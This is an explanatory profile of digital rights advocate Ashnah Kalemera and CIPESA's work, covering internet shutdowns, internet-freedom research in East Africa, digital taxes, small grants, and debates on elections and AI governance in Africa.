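# Ashnah Kalemera: digital rights work at CIPESA

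## Who is Ashnah Kalemera, and what posts has she held?

Ashnah Kalemera is Head of Programmes at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), where she has worked since at least 2014. CIPESA, based in Kampala, Uganda, studies how African governments use and regulate information and communication technologies (ICT), such as phones, computers and the internet. It also presses for policies that protect people's rights. Kalemera coordinates projects that run in several countries, and the work includes training journalists and officials.

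Her present title is new. It was on CIPESA's staff page in September 2026, but in April that page still listed her as Programme Manager, and her individual profile, CIPESA's *Ashnah Kalemera*, still had the older title in July. CIPESA does not seem to have published a date for the change. Someone edited the staff page between April and September, but that does not firmly date the promotion because CIPESA updates the page unevenly. In September, it still listed a colleague who joined in 2007 as having "seven years" of experience.

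### What CIPESA does

CIPESA began in 2004 as one of two centres under a programme funded by Britain's Department for International Development to widen access to ICT in Africa. CIPESA's *Our Vision* traces the idea to *Louder Voices*, a report for the department. The report identified the lack of easy, affordable and timely information about ICT policy as a key barrier to effective and inclusive policymaking.

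CIPESA's purpose has shifted a little since then. In its older *About us*, ICT was meant to support "development and poverty reduction", while the current text lists good governance, human rights and livelihoods. CIPESA has also expanded to work across Africa, with staff in Uganda, Kenya and Cameroon, according to the Mott Foundation's *General Purposes*, which records a $200,000 grant for 2026 and 2027.

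Mott, an American foundation, had given the same sum for 2024 and 2025 under the same heading, *General Purposes*. The Hewlett Foundation's *Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa* records a larger grant of $400,000 for general running costs over two years from August 2022. The British Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Grantee profile* also covers CIPESA but gives no amount.

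Much of CIPESA's work starts from research. *Turning Digital Transformation into Rights-Respecting Governance* counts more than 100 CIPESA research reports since 2023, among them the yearly *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*, which began in 2014. In 2018 CIPESA developed a method for estimating what an internet disruption costs an economy in sub-Saharan Africa, and a widely used online cost calculator later drew on it. CIPESA also helps governments write policy. Lesotho and Liberia validated national data governance policies in 2025 with its technical support, and it has contributed to draft national strategies on artificial intelligence in Kenya and Uganda. It makes small grants to other groups through the Africa Digital Rights Fund.

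CIPESA was a co-petitioner in two cases in which judges found parts of Uganda's Computer Misuse Act unconstitutional. The first case concerned a clause on "offensive communication", and the more recent one concerned provisions that criminalized some social media use and online speech. CIPESA is also one of several groups, among them the Bloggers Association of Kenya, that went to court in Kenya over internet shutdowns. In May 2025, the High Court there issued interim orders forbidding further interference with internet access until it decides the case.

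It is harder to judge how much this work has achieved, because the figures come from CIPESA itself. It has trained more than 300 regulators, policymakers, judges and business people from 18 African countries, and 68% of them later reported applying data protection principles at work. These are trainees' own reports to the organisation that trained them, so they are weak evidence that the trainees' institutions changed. The court rulings and the two national policies are firmer results, though CIPESA shares the credit with other petitioners and the governments involved.

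CIPESA also hosts the annual Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa (FIFAfrica), a conference for campaigners, officials, journalists, companies and researchers. When it started in 2014, discussions were mostly about internet access and access to information, according to CIPESA's *FIFAfrica26 Agenda Reveals Africa’s Tech Ecosystem is Keeping in Tandem* (2026). The forum stayed in Kampala for its first three years and went to Johannesburg in 2017, a move CIPESA announced in *Internet Forum 2017* (2017). Ghana, Ethiopia, Zambia, Tanzania and Senegal have hosted it since. According to CIPESA's *FIFAfrica* (2025), it grew from 80 participants to more than 500 at the 2024 meeting in Dakar.

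The 13th forum took place in Balaclava, Mauritius, from 28 September to 1 October 2026. CIPESA chose the sessions from more than 450 proposals. *FIFAfrica26* (2026), published by the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network to which CIPESA belongs, reports around 500 participants. *FIFAFRICA26 : Les droits numériques et la liberté sur Internet abordés* (2026), in the Mauritian newspaper Le Mauricien, reports more than 300 delegates from 60 countries. The forum closed with the launch of the 2026 *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*. The report examines how digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for things like digital identity, payments and data exchange, affects human rights and democratic participation in 11 African countries (CIPESA, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26*, 2026).

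### Digital rights and internet shutdowns

Kalemera works in digital rights, which are human rights as they apply to digital technology. At first the term mostly meant free expression, internet freedom and privacy online. Digital Rights Community's *What are Digital Rights?* explains that it now also covers surveillance, censorship, disinformation and, increasingly, the social effects of artificial intelligence. For example, people have digital rights when they can criticise a minister online without fear of arrest, or send a message that the police do not read.

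None of this is much use to someone who cannot get online. Access Now, an international campaign group, defines an internet shutdown as "an intentional disruption of internet or electronic communications" that leaves them unusable for a particular population or place, often to control the flow of information. A government can have the whole network cut or slowed until it is useless, or block particular platforms.

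On 13 January 2026, two days before Uganda's general election, the Uganda Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, ordered every mobile operator and internet provider to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026), the official reasons were to prevent online misinformation, electoral fraud and violence. The order exempted hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms, utilities and the electoral commission's portal. It also halted SIM card sales.

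A week earlier, the regulator had publicly said it would not block the internet. Starlink, a satellite service that might have offered a way around the shutdown, had already cut off its Ugandan users on 1 January at the regulator's request. The Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026) reports both facts and gives the length of the shutdown as four days and five hours, which means access began to return at about 11 p.m. on 17 January, two days after the vote.

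Internet access was only partly restored. Once the network was back, OONI, a project that gathers measurements of internet censorship from volunteers, found WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X blocked. The evidence in OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) is limited because few people in Uganda run the tests and a worldwide fault made the WhatsApp results less reliable until 20 January. But the regulator confirmed the blocks. TRT Afrika's *Uganda says internet fully restored countrywide after January 15 elections* (2026) reported that the regulator announced the end of all restrictions on 26 January.

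Juliet Nanfuka (2026), a colleague of Kalemera's at CIPESA, writes in *Navigating The Aftermath of Uganda’s Internet Shutdown* that traders and motorcycle taxi riders who normally take mobile money had to go back to cash. The biometric kits for checking voters' identity failed on polling day. An Electoral Commission spokesperson acknowledged that verification needed an internet connection, and the fallback was to check voters by hand. Nanfuka sees a pattern of escalation, since Uganda had also blocked social media around the 2016 election and cut the whole internet around the 2021 election.

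CIPESA (2026) condemned the disruption while it was still going on. It cited the Uganda Law Society, which holds that the regulator may order a block only after a state of emergency has been formally declared, and none had been. CIPESA also argued that a shutdown is a disproportionate response to security concerns, and that governments should use lawful and narrower measures. CIPESA issued the statement in its own name, so it is evidence of the organisation's position but not of what Kalemera herself said.

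### Education and career

Kalemera has a BSc in Computer and Management Sciences from the University of Warwick in England and an MSc in Informatics, with a major in Electronic Government, from Örebro University in Sweden. Electronic government is the study of how public bodies use digital systems to provide services, run their administration and deal with citizens. A researcher might ask why one country's online tax system works and another's fails, who cannot use it, or whether officials behave differently once their records are public. The field is close to CIPESA's work. CIPESA's executive director, Wairagala Wakabi, also earned a master's in informatics at Örebro, followed by a doctorate there specialising in e-government.

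Her career before CIPESA is known only in outline. Her earliest dated biography, from the 2014 Cyber Dialogue conference, describes work in the United Kingdom, Spain and Uganda in "a wide range of industries". It lists mobile telecommunications, engineering, public relations, corporate relations, research, learning management and information systems management. It gives no employers or dates and doesn't indicate which job she did in which country.

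Kalemera was program officer at CIPESA in the 2014 biography and Programmes Officer in CIPESA's *Ashnah Kalemera*, a short notice from September 2016. She was Programme Manager by the time of a 2018 conference in Accra, according to re:publica's *Ashnah Kalemera*. Going by CIPESA's own listings, she kept that title for more than seven years before becoming Head of Programmes.

The 2018 biography is also the first of these to describe her duties. She "coordinates multi-country projects" that promote the use of ICT in democratic processes and citizen participation. The projects include training for citizen journalists, mainstream media staff and government officials.

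Later biographies elsewhere repeat that description almost word for word, and CIPESA still had it on its staff page in September 2026, under her new title. These copies all appear to come from one text, so they do not confirm one another. They also do not explain how a Head of Programmes at CIPESA differs from a Programme Manager.

### Roles outside CIPESA

Kalemera currently has two outside roles. One is on the Board of International Media Support (IMS), a non-profit with headquarters in Copenhagen. According to ReliefWeb's *International Media Support*, it was founded in 2001 after the conflicts in Rwanda and the Balkans, where media had helped to incite war, and it works with local media organisations in many countries. CIPESA calls the body the IMS "Advisory Board", but IMS, which is the better authority on the name, calls it the Board. IMS welcomed her as one of four new members, alongside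 Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan; Heba Gamal, an American technology executive; and Guy Berger, a former UNESCO director. She had joined by December 2023, the date of a photograph of the IMS Board that includes her.

She also sits on the advisory board of the Internet Freedom Fund. This is a programme of the Open Technology Fund, an American non-profit that pays for tools and research to help people get around online censorship and surveillance.

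A third role has ended, at Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works to bring human rights into digital policy. CIPESA's staff page listed it among her current advisory boards in April 2026. By September, CIPESA described her role there in the past tense and called the body the "Board", without giving dates. Global Partners Digital's *Ashnah Kalemera* is her standard biography and does not mention a role there.

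Kalemera's 2014 biography lists her as a member of the Cyber Stewards Network, but her later biographies don't mention it. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance and censorship, ran the network to connect organisations, mostly in the global South, that do research and advocacy for an open and secure internet. Citizen Lab's *CIPESA* names the organisation as the network's partner, so she may have belonged through her job.

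Four conferences or foundations have carried her biography:

- Cyber Dialogue, a University of Toronto forum on internet security and governance, in 2014.
- FIFAfrica in 2016, in whose participants' section CIPESA filed *Ashnah Kalemera*, the notice from that September.
- re:publica Accra in 2018, the Ghanaian edition of a Berlin conference on digital society.
- The Skoll Foundation, an American funder of social entrepreneurs, whose undated *Ashnah Kalemera* has her as Programmes Manager.

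None of the four biographies names a session or talk, so they are evidence that she was connected with each event or body, but not of anything she said there.

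## What research has she worked on?

Kalemera is credited on at least two studies of internet freedom in East Africa, from 2014 and 2017, and was listed as a speaker at a July 2021 CIPESA workshop on digital taxes. Both studies were team efforts, so their findings are not evidence of her personal views.

CIPESA launched its report *State of internet freedoms in East Africa, 2014* (2014) in Kampala on 23 May that year. The report covers laws and government actions from 2010 to April 2014 in Burundi, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, according to Citizen Lab's *Launch Of The Internet Freedoms In East Africa 2014 Report* (2014). Kalemera sat on its four-person research steering committee with Lillian Nalwoga, Juliet Nanfuka and Wairagala Wakabi. CIPESA lists the researchers and reviewers separately, which suggests that the committee directed the work more than it wrote it.

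The main finding was that many laws and state actions in the region contradicted rights in the countries' own constitutions. Edris Kisambira, summarising the report for CIPESA, adds that governments were applying some laws to the internet that were not written for it. In Ethiopia, the state's telecommunications monopoly allowed it to carry out mass surveillance and filter critics' websites.

### The 2017 study

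The later study is Small Media's *Safeguarding Civil Society*, which looks at internet freedom in East Africa and at how well civil society groups there protect themselves online. Small Media, a London-based digital rights group, worked with CIPESA, DefendDefenders and CIPIT. DefendDefenders supports human rights defenders in the region, and CIPIT is a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

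Kalemera is one of 14 researchers named in the credits, three of them from CIPESA. The credits don't show which parts she worked on. The researchers in Rwanda are anonymous. One of the three researchers in Tanzania, Maxence Melo, is also one of the study's cases. Melo co-founded JamiiForums, a popular discussion site. In December 2016, the month the interviews began, police detained him for five days after he refused to tell them who had posted certain material. Prosecutors charged him with obstructing an investigation.

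The team first compared the laws of Burundi, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda with the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, a set of 13 principles that African civil society groups drew up in 2014. All five countries fell short on most of the principles. Civil war prevented fieldwork in South Sudan, so the rest of the study covers the other four.

There, local researchers interviewed 39 civil society organisations for 45 to 90 minutes each about the digital threats they feared, the training they had received and the tools they used. The groups included radio stations, anti-corruption campaigners and gay rights organisations. The study refers to each group by a code, such as "B4" or "R7".

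The team also tested five internet providers in each country between 1 December 2016 and 28 February 2017. The software requests a website from the local network and again from a control server elsewhere. If the results differ, someone may be blocking the site. Another test looks for "middleboxes", devices that inspect and manage network traffic, by sending a deliberately malformed request to a server that returns whatever it receives. If the request comes back altered or triggers an error, a middlebox has probably handled it.

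Small Media reports these results for the four countries. The threat scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how many of four dangers (phishing, surveillance, hacking and censorship) the groups feared from the state or from others. The resilience score is the average share of groups using each of eight tools, such as antivirus software and email encryption.

| Country | Groups interviewed | State threat | Non-state threat | Resilience | Websites blocked | Middleboxes found |
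|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 10 | 48 | 18 | 35 | 0 of 1,258 | 0 |
| Rwanda | 7 | 20 | 40 | 37 | 9 of 1,108 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 12 | 43 | 27 | 35 | 0 of 1,157 | 1 |
| Uganda | 10 | 73 | 40 | 44 | 0 of 1,330 | 3 |

### Findings by country

Ugandan groups were the most worried and the best trained. All ten feared state surveillance, seven feared state censorship, and nine had received digital security training. The director of an anti-corruption group recalled meeting a security operative who seemed to know about a contract the group had recently signed with a donor. Ugandan law requires telecoms companies to install equipment that lets the state intercept communications.

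The tests found no blocked websites in Uganda, but this is limited evidence of openness because the government tended to block whole platforms for short periods. It blocked Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp on election day in February 2016 and again at the presidential inauguration in May. Tests between December and February could not detect such blocks. In the January 2026 shutdown, the government went further, cutting all public internet access and, as Nanfuka writes, blocking data roaming to other countries in a regional network.

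The Cybercrimes Act of 2015 was the law that most threatened internet freedom in Tanzania. Publishing "false, deceptive, misleading or inaccurate" information online carried a fine of at least three million shillings (about $1,300), at least six months in prison, or both. Within months, the authorities had used the Act against ten social media users. Human rights groups challenged several of its provisions, but in December 2016 the High Court struck down only one, which let the public prosecutor punish suspects who confessed before trial.

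Tanzanian groups most feared hacking by the state, which worried eight of the 12. One also worried that other charities might steal its funding proposals to win the same contracts. None of the 12 used a password manager, and one that had been trained to use such software still didn't trust it. The tests found no blocked sites in Tanzania either. But by the 2025 election, the authorities were imposing a partial internet shutdown. An official quoted in Amnesty International's *Internet Shutdowns and Human Rights* called it the third internet blockade in less than a year.

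The tests found nine blocked websites, all in Rwanda. Each carried criticism of the government or reports on human rights. One, The Rwandan, was unavailable on all five networks, while three others were blocked on only one. The researchers thought this suggested a high-level decision. That is plausible given the sites' similar content, although the providers did not all block the same ones.

Rwanda's low score for state threats is misleading. Many groups refused to be interviewed, which the researchers attributed to fear of reprisals, and two of the seven that took part would not discuss threats. One of those two used all eight security tools, more than any other group in the country. A 2013 law lets the police, army and intelligence services intercept private communications with a warrant from a prosecutor appointed by the justice minister. In urgent cases, the prosecutor can give the warrant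 verbally and write it up within 24 hours.

Burundi blocked social media on mobile phones for about two weeks during protests in 2015, though many people got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide which sites a person visits. In August 2016 the authorities arrested 56 members of a WhatsApp group over allegedly defamatory messages. They released 46, and eight stayed in prison.

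Seven of the ten Burundian groups feared state hacking. Some groups had only one computer. In March 2015 several had received emails from someone claiming to be a computer security engineer in Lyon, who warned them about recent attacks on civil society and sent a malicious link disguised as a safer email service.

The study covers only the law in South Sudan. A 2014 act gave the security service power to arrest people, search property and monitor communications without clear oversight by judges.

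### Recommendations and reliability

None of the five countries had a comprehensive data protection law, and the team urged their governments to pass one. It also called for training judges in how human rights apply online and for clearer limits on interception. It recommended that Burundi adopt a freedom of information law, Rwanda stop blocking critical websites wholesale, Tanzania amend its Cybercrimes Act, and Uganda repeal laws that target minorities.

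Other recommendations are for companies and trainers. Internet providers should disclose what their middleboxes are for, since the same device can speed up a network, block pornography or spy on users. Digital security trainers should return after a course to check that people are using what they learned. The interviews support this last recommendation well, because several groups had the tools but ignored them.

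Progress since then has been uneven across Africa. Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) describes a review of 29 countries by Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation. A few countries had passed progressive data protection laws, while many governments had increased shutdowns, surveillance and arrests.

The 2017 study's findings on each country's laws are its most reliable part, because they rest mostly on statutes, court rulings and documented arrests. The scores are less reliable, because seven to 12 organisations cannot represent a country's civil society, and the threat scores measure what people feared (or were willing to admit fearing), which may differ greatly from the danger they faced.

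One problem with the resilience score is that it counts using cloud storage, such as Dropbox, as a security practice. Eight of the ten Ugandan groups used cloud storage, compared with two of the nine scored in Burundi. Without that item, Uganda's score would fall from 44 to about 39 and Burundi's would rise to about 37, so most of Uganda's apparent lead would disappear.

The annexes also contain errors. The main text lists four Burundian groups with security training and two Rwandan ones, but the annex lists six and four. The annex on network tests gives Tanzania five blocked websites and three middleboxes, and Uganda one middlebox. The two countries' rates of internet use are also reversed, so someone may have swapped part of their rows, but a swap doesn't explain the five blocked sites. The chapter names the networks concerned, so its figures are probably better.

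The researchers also acknowledged that they tested only five networks per country, and that the software produces both false alarms and misses. Their lists combined popular websites with others that local researchers considered relevant, so they could have missed other blocked sites. These limits make it hard to accept their broadest conclusion, that surveillance increases and censorship declines as more people in a country go online. Data from four countries over 90 days is too little to establish a trend, and the later shutdowns in Uganda and Tanzania count against it.

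### The 2021 workshop on digital taxes

Kalemera's talk "Lessons from select African countries" was on the programme of a CIPESA workshop on 8 July 2021. She and three other speakers, including the head of the online retailer Jumia in Uganda, shared a 40-minute session on how taxes affect users and national economies. The programme, CIPESA's *Impact of Digital Taxation on Digital Rights in Africa* (2021), gives the title of her talk but not its text or the countries she chose. Her profile in it lists her as a member of the advisory board of Global Partners Digital at the time.

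A "digital tax" can be a charge on people for using certain apps, a tax on the revenue that a foreign platform earns in a country, or value-added tax (VAT) on digital services, as on other purchases. In 2020, Mauritius chose VAT, set at 15% on digital services that foreign companies sell to consumers there.

From July 2018, Uganda's social media tax required anyone using services such as Facebook, WhatsApp or Twitter to pay 200 shillings, about five US cents, for each day of use. Phone companies collected the money and blocked the services until the customer paid.

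The tax of five cents a day was a lot for people who bought data in small amounts. The cheapest daily bundle in the 2017 study cost 300 shillings, so the tax would have added two-thirds to the cost of a day online. It would have added 15% to 24% for someone who bought a gigabyte a month and used social media every day. Internet subscriptions fell by more than two million in the first three months of the tax, and many people used VPNs to avoid paying it.

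Uganda dropped the tax on 1 July 2021, a week before the workshop, and replaced it with a 12% duty on internet data. People can't avoid the duty by using a VPN, because it is part of the price of the data, and those who never use social media pay it too. The programme does not show whether Kalemera used Uganda as an example in her talk, though it would have been an obvious one.

Governments had a case for taxing the digital economy. The pandemic had shrunk their revenue while more business moved online, and tax rules written for shops and factories did not fit foreign platforms well. In South Africa, a panel on media ethics had recommended looking at ways to tax the local operations of Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google, with part of the money supporting a more diverse media.

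CIPESA accepted that tax rules had to adjust but objected to countries acting alone. It worried that a model law from the African Tax Administration Forum, a body of national tax authorities, would encourage conflicting taxes across countries. It preferred an international agreement and welcomed VAT systems like the one in Mauritius. It also wanted the workshop to examine how digital taxes affect free expression and access to information.

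The speakers had interests on both sides and included a tax policy manager from Facebook, who gave a presentation, and an official from the Uganda Revenue Authority, who was on the panel that followed. The case against charging users is stronger than the case against taxing platforms, because a daily fee takes the same amount from a market trader as from a bank manager and can push the trader offline. VAT can also raise prices for users, but it rises with what they spend and doesn't require them to pay before sending a message.

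## What has she said about funding, elections and AI?

Kalemera has written mostly about funding. Her latest signed articles, *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits* and *CIPESA Announces Largest ADRF Grants*, announce awards from the Africa Digital Rights Fund (ADRF), which CIPESA runs. On elections, she has argued that institutions should keep protecting free speech while dealing with online threats, but the only sources for this are one short quotation and a colleague's paraphrase. Her views on AI are better documented. In June 2025 she opened a panel at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum by warning that poorly governed AI could deepen inequality, weaken democracy and make Africa more dependent on foreign technology.

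### The Africa Digital Rights Fund

CIPESA launched the fund in April 2019 to reach groups that larger donors tend to pass over. The first call for applications offered $1,000 to $10,000 for projects of up to six months. Small organisations could apply even if they had no legal registration or too few staff to manage a big grant. The fund also covers urgent work that cannot wait for a donor's lengthy application process. By 2020 the maximum grant had doubled to $20,000.

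For most rounds, CIPESA publishes a call for proposals and reviewers choose among the applicants. In the second round, CIPESA staff and five outside experts used criteria such as the applicant's track record, the need for the project and whether the budget was realistic. In the tenth, two internal committees and a committee of independent experts reviewed the applications. The outside reviewers are a useful check because CIPESA funds some groups it already works with.

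Kalemera signed the announcements for at least the second, sixth, ninth and tenth rounds. The table combines figures from those announcements with figures for the first round and the eighth, the latter from CIPESA (2024). The averages and success rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Round | Total awarded | Initiatives | Average grant | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
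| 1 (2019) | $65,000 | 10 | $6,500 | – | – |
| 2 | $152,000 | 14 | $10,857 | 164 | 8.5% |
| 6 | $82,000 | 10 | $8,200 | 283 | 3.5% |
| 8 (2024) | $134,000 | 10 | $13,400 | 130 | 7.7% |
| 9 (2025) | $140,000 | 11 | $12,727 | no open call | – |
| 10 (2026) | $320,000 | 18 | $17,778 | 430 | 4.2% |

Grants have become larger and competition has increased, though not steadily. The fifth round drew 120 applications and the seventh drew 280. The tenth drew 430, a record by a wide margin, but its applicants had slightly better odds than those in the sixth round because CIPESA had far more money to give.

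In the tenth-round article, Wairagala Wakabi, CIPESA's executive director, says the number of applications "reflects the changing funding landscape". Kalemera had made a similar point in 2024, when she attributed growth in the number of applicants to demand for seed funding. Applications had in fact just fallen from 280 to 130. But CIPESA had limited that round to "tech accountability", roughly the effort to make technology companies answer for harm their products do, and many applicants sent strong proposals on other subjects anyway, so she may well have been right about the demand.

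Her undated ninth-round article is probably from 2025, since she mentions the January 2025 rebel attacks in Goma and the end of American funding. She argues that donors' changing priorities "crippled" digital rights work that was making progress despite growing authoritarianism. CIPESA gave $140,000 in bridge funding to eleven past and present partners, and used a survey on the American cuts to help choose them.

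American money had made up 20% to 60% of the surveyed groups' annual budgets. Some 92% had cut back their programmes, one in three had cut staff, and more than 90% did not know whether they could keep operating beyond two months. Kalemera does not say how many groups answered. Both 92% and one in three would fit a sample of 12, so it may have been very small. The groups also had a reason to stress their difficulties to a possible funder. Still, CIPESA had lost funding too, according to Wakabi, and an average grant of about $12,700 would keep a group that had lost half its budget running only a little longer.

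Kalemera wrote the tenth-round article in early 2026, after Guinea's presidential election but before the legislative polls due that May. TechMoran's *African Digital Rights Fund Backs 18 Projects Across 14 Countries* was online by late April. The fund reached Guinea, Liberia and Madagascar for the first time. One grantee is preparing materials to train judges in Kenya and South Africa on online abuse and disinformation. Another will write Somali and Swahili guides to data rights for refugees at Dadaab in Kenya.

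Some of the money also goes to extending CIPESA's own programmes. Three projects on disability will use CIPESA's indicators for accessible technology, and a Liberian group will prepare people for the data governance policy that CIPESA helped develop.

It is hard to tell what past grants have achieved. CIPESA's *Safeguarding African Democracies Against AI-Driven Disinformation* describes a project by Thraets, a civic technology group, to help citizens and journalists detect false content during elections. CIPESA's *Introducing “Community Fakes”, A Crowdsourcing Platform to Combat AI-Generated Deepfakes* presents a platform that also resulted from the fund's work. The training and the platform are real outputs, but they do not show whether fewer voters were deceived by false content.

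Some grantees have lasted. Eight of the eleven groups in the ninth round appear to have had earlier ADRF grants. Four of those, in Ivory Coast, Somalia, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo, were in the second round about five years earlier. CIPESA could only pick groups that still existed, so these figures don't show how many other grantees closed.

### Elections and online speech

In the May 2024 announcement of the eighth round, Kalemera spoke of "the urgent need to counter the harms of technology in electoral processes". That year's grantees included a South African legal centre that planned to go to court over online harms, and Research ICT Africa, which was to campaign for researchers' access to data from social media companies. According to CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2024* (2024), X charged at least $42,000 a month for its data, about three times the average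 grant in that round.

Kalemera spoke about elections again in February 2026, when she opened the discussion at a meeting in Nairobi on Kenya's 2027 vote. CIPESA held the meeting with the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a Kenyan state body that works to ease tensions between communities. According to Oriko (2026), in *Stakeholders in Kenya Commit to Safeguarding the Country’s 2027 General Elections*, she argued for balancing the integrity of the vote and the country's security against civic space, meaning people's freedom to speak, organise and take part in public life. She said free speech, access to information and participation should remain priorities even as institutions dealt with digital risks. She also called for responsible sharing of content and for including young people in the conversation.

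Oriko, writing for CIPESA, paraphrased these remarks, so Kalemera's exact words are not known, and "balancing" could cover many positions. But the point had some force because her audience included police, regulators and electoral officials in a country that had shut down the internet during protests in June 2024. The following January, the incoming minister for ICT had pledged to be ready to do it again if national security was under threat.

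People at the meeting also warned that deepfakes were getting harder to detect and could distort voters' views. Oriko does not attribute this warning to Kalemera or any other speaker. In October 2026 the commission published a report listing the misuse of AI among the main threats to a peaceful election, according to Kambua (2026) in *Kenya’s 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*.

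Governments that restrict the internet around elections usually argue that false or inflammatory posts can lead to violence before anyone corrects them. When Senegal's government blocked mobile data in February 2024, during protests over a postponed election, it cited "hateful and subversive messages" on social media. Uganda's regulator defended its January 2026 shutdown as "a necessary and proportionate step" (quoted in Internet Society Uganda Chapter, 2026).

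The concern has some basis. Participants in Nairobi described false stories moving from X to WhatsApp within minutes, and CIPESA complains that social media companies respond slowly to harmful content in Africa. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, Facebook's algorithms helped spread posts that incited violence.

CIPESA replies that any restriction should be overseen by judges and pass a three-part test: it must have a basis in law, be necessary, and be proportionate to the threat. A national shutdown is very hard to justify on those terms. Kambua points out that it can silence election observers and journalists and leave rumours unchallenged. CIPESA also estimates that Mauritania's 23-day mobile internet disruption after its 2024 election cost at least $4.8 million.

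CIPESA also objects to vague laws against false information. Masters (2026), in *When Fighting Disinformation Becomes a Threat to Freedom*, writes that Kenya and Uganda have used such laws to prosecute people for what seems to be protected speech. Masters proposes instead to target the networks that design and pay for disinformation, and to make political campaigns disclose who funds their online content.

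A case in Tanzania supports the objection. In September 2025, shortly before a general election, the regulator suspended JamiiForums' online licence for three months. *Digital Access As A Tool To Defend Democracy* (Nanfuka, 2025) reports JamiiForums' account that it was suspended for covering a coal mine's ownership and the president's meetings with a controversial businessman, allegedly "without verifying the facts". JamiiForums had an ADRF grant in 2024 to fight disinformation.

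CIPESA has a strong case against shutdowns and broad "false news" laws. Its case is weaker on speed, since a court may need days to rule on a post that spreads in minutes. The Nairobi participants asked for agencies to agree on procedures well before the vote, which would help.

### How much AI affected the 2024 elections

CIPESA's 2024 report looked at technology in elections during a year when about 20 African countries were due to vote. Its researchers reviewed existing studies, media coverage and laws, and interviewed experts on elections and digital rights. The report names no authors, so it is evidence of CIPESA's position, not Kalemera's.

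The researchers found AI-generated disinformation in several campaigns, but less than many had feared. In South Africa, someone altered a 2017 television interview so that Donald Trump appeared to endorse the uMkhonto weSizwe party. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, found only a few such videos there. Most of the false posts used crude edits or real pictures and videos taken out of context.

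Rwanda had a more organised campaign. Researchers at Clemson University in the United States identified 464 accounts that posted 650,000 messages on X and used ChatGPT and similar tools to imitate popular support for the government. The number of messages crowded out critics, so no single message needed to fool anyone.

CIPESA acknowledges that nobody knows the full extent of AI disinformation that year or its effect on voters. One of its explanations for the low numbers is that people in the region lacked the skills to spot sophisticated fakes, which would mean there were more fakes than the researchers counted.

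### Artificial intelligence

In her tenth-round article, Kalemera writes that women "remain largely excluded" as discussions of AI and its governance become established in Africa, but she gives no figures. One of the grants is for Women in Data Science and AI Zambia, which will train people to detect algorithmic bias, where a system works worse for some groups than for others. For example, a hiring tool that learned mostly from men's CVs might rank women lower. The group will also set up a national network to give women more say in Zambia's AI policy. The network addresses the exclusion more directly than the training, because learning to test a system does not in itself give women a part in policy discussions.

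Two other grants fund work on AI and politics. Djikke Media will run workshops in Guinea on deepfake detection, fact-checking and online investigation. In Uganda, a new organisation called the House of Seshat will study how social media and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) are shaping political debate and accountability.

Kalemera's fullest remarks on AI are from the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, where she moderated a panel on 26 June 2025. She spoke of AI's "huge transformative potential" and its risks. She said Africa was underrepresented in AI development, and that limited research funding, gaps in regulation and the dominance of multinational companies were holding back local work. She also mentioned low wages in the African labour markets that supply AI companies. "The risk of AI-driven digital neocolonialism is growing," she said, according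 to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). The IGF's live captions, published under the same title (2025), have "AI-driven colonialism" and misspell her first name.

She seems to have used "neocolonialism" to mean that foreign powers and companies would shape AI in Africa for their own benefit. To counter this, she proposed that African countries develop their own rules, based on fairness, transparency and inclusion and suited to local conditions.

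She asked each speaker what would make AI strengthen democratic government instead of undermining it. Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, replied that AI was already doing damage through automated disinformation and surveillance. Lacina Koné, head of the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, said that more than 1,000 African startups were relying on AI models located outside the continent. That is good evidence of dependence, but "neocolonialism" is a stronger claim, since the startups chose those models and presumably find them useful.

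Kalemera ended more hopefully, saying that with the right investments Africa "stands to benefit significantly". She listed priorities from the discussion, including public education, funding and infrastructure, and called impact assessments "a very, very good one". These assessments examine whom a system might harm before anyone uses it. Most of her list summarised what others had said, so her opening remarks are a better guide to her own views. Even those may partly reflect the organisers' framing, as the German development ministry hosted the session.

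Her point about representation has since gained some support. Nalwoga (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, reports that only two African heads of state attended the global AI summit in February 2026 and only 11 African countries endorsed its declaration.

Kalemera also spoke about AI and work on a panel at MozFest House Zambia, an event linked to the Mozilla Foundation. The foundation's undated *AI in Africa Promise Pitfalls and Politics* paraphrases her warning that AI could increase surveillance and reduce workers' autonomy.

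### CIPESA's 2025 report on AI

Three months after the Norway panel, CIPESA published *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), a study of AI and democracy in 14 African countries. It lists five editors and a team of country researchers, but not Kalemera. The researchers reviewed laws, policies and existing studies and interviewed people from government, business, the media, universities and civil society. The study covers some of the concerns she has raised, especially surveillance and dependence on foreign AI, but its findings are best treated as her employer's.

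The researchers found that AI had benefits. In Kenya, a service called Sauti ya Bajeti lets people ask questions about the national budget and track spending. AI tools also translate material into local languages and help journalists check facts. But the researchers also found that unchecked surveillance with tools like facial recognition was discouraging people from protesting or speaking freely.

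CIPESA was more pessimistic about AI and elections than it had been a year earlier, calling AI-generated disinformation "a present and growing threat" to electoral integrity. Much of its evidence is a long list of fakes. Some are about elections, such as a video in which Joe Biden appeared to support Namibia's ruling party. Others have little to do with elections, such as fake endorsements of a blood pressure cure in Nigeria and a false story about Bill Gates selling "maggot milk". The list shows that fakes are common, but not that they changed how people voted.

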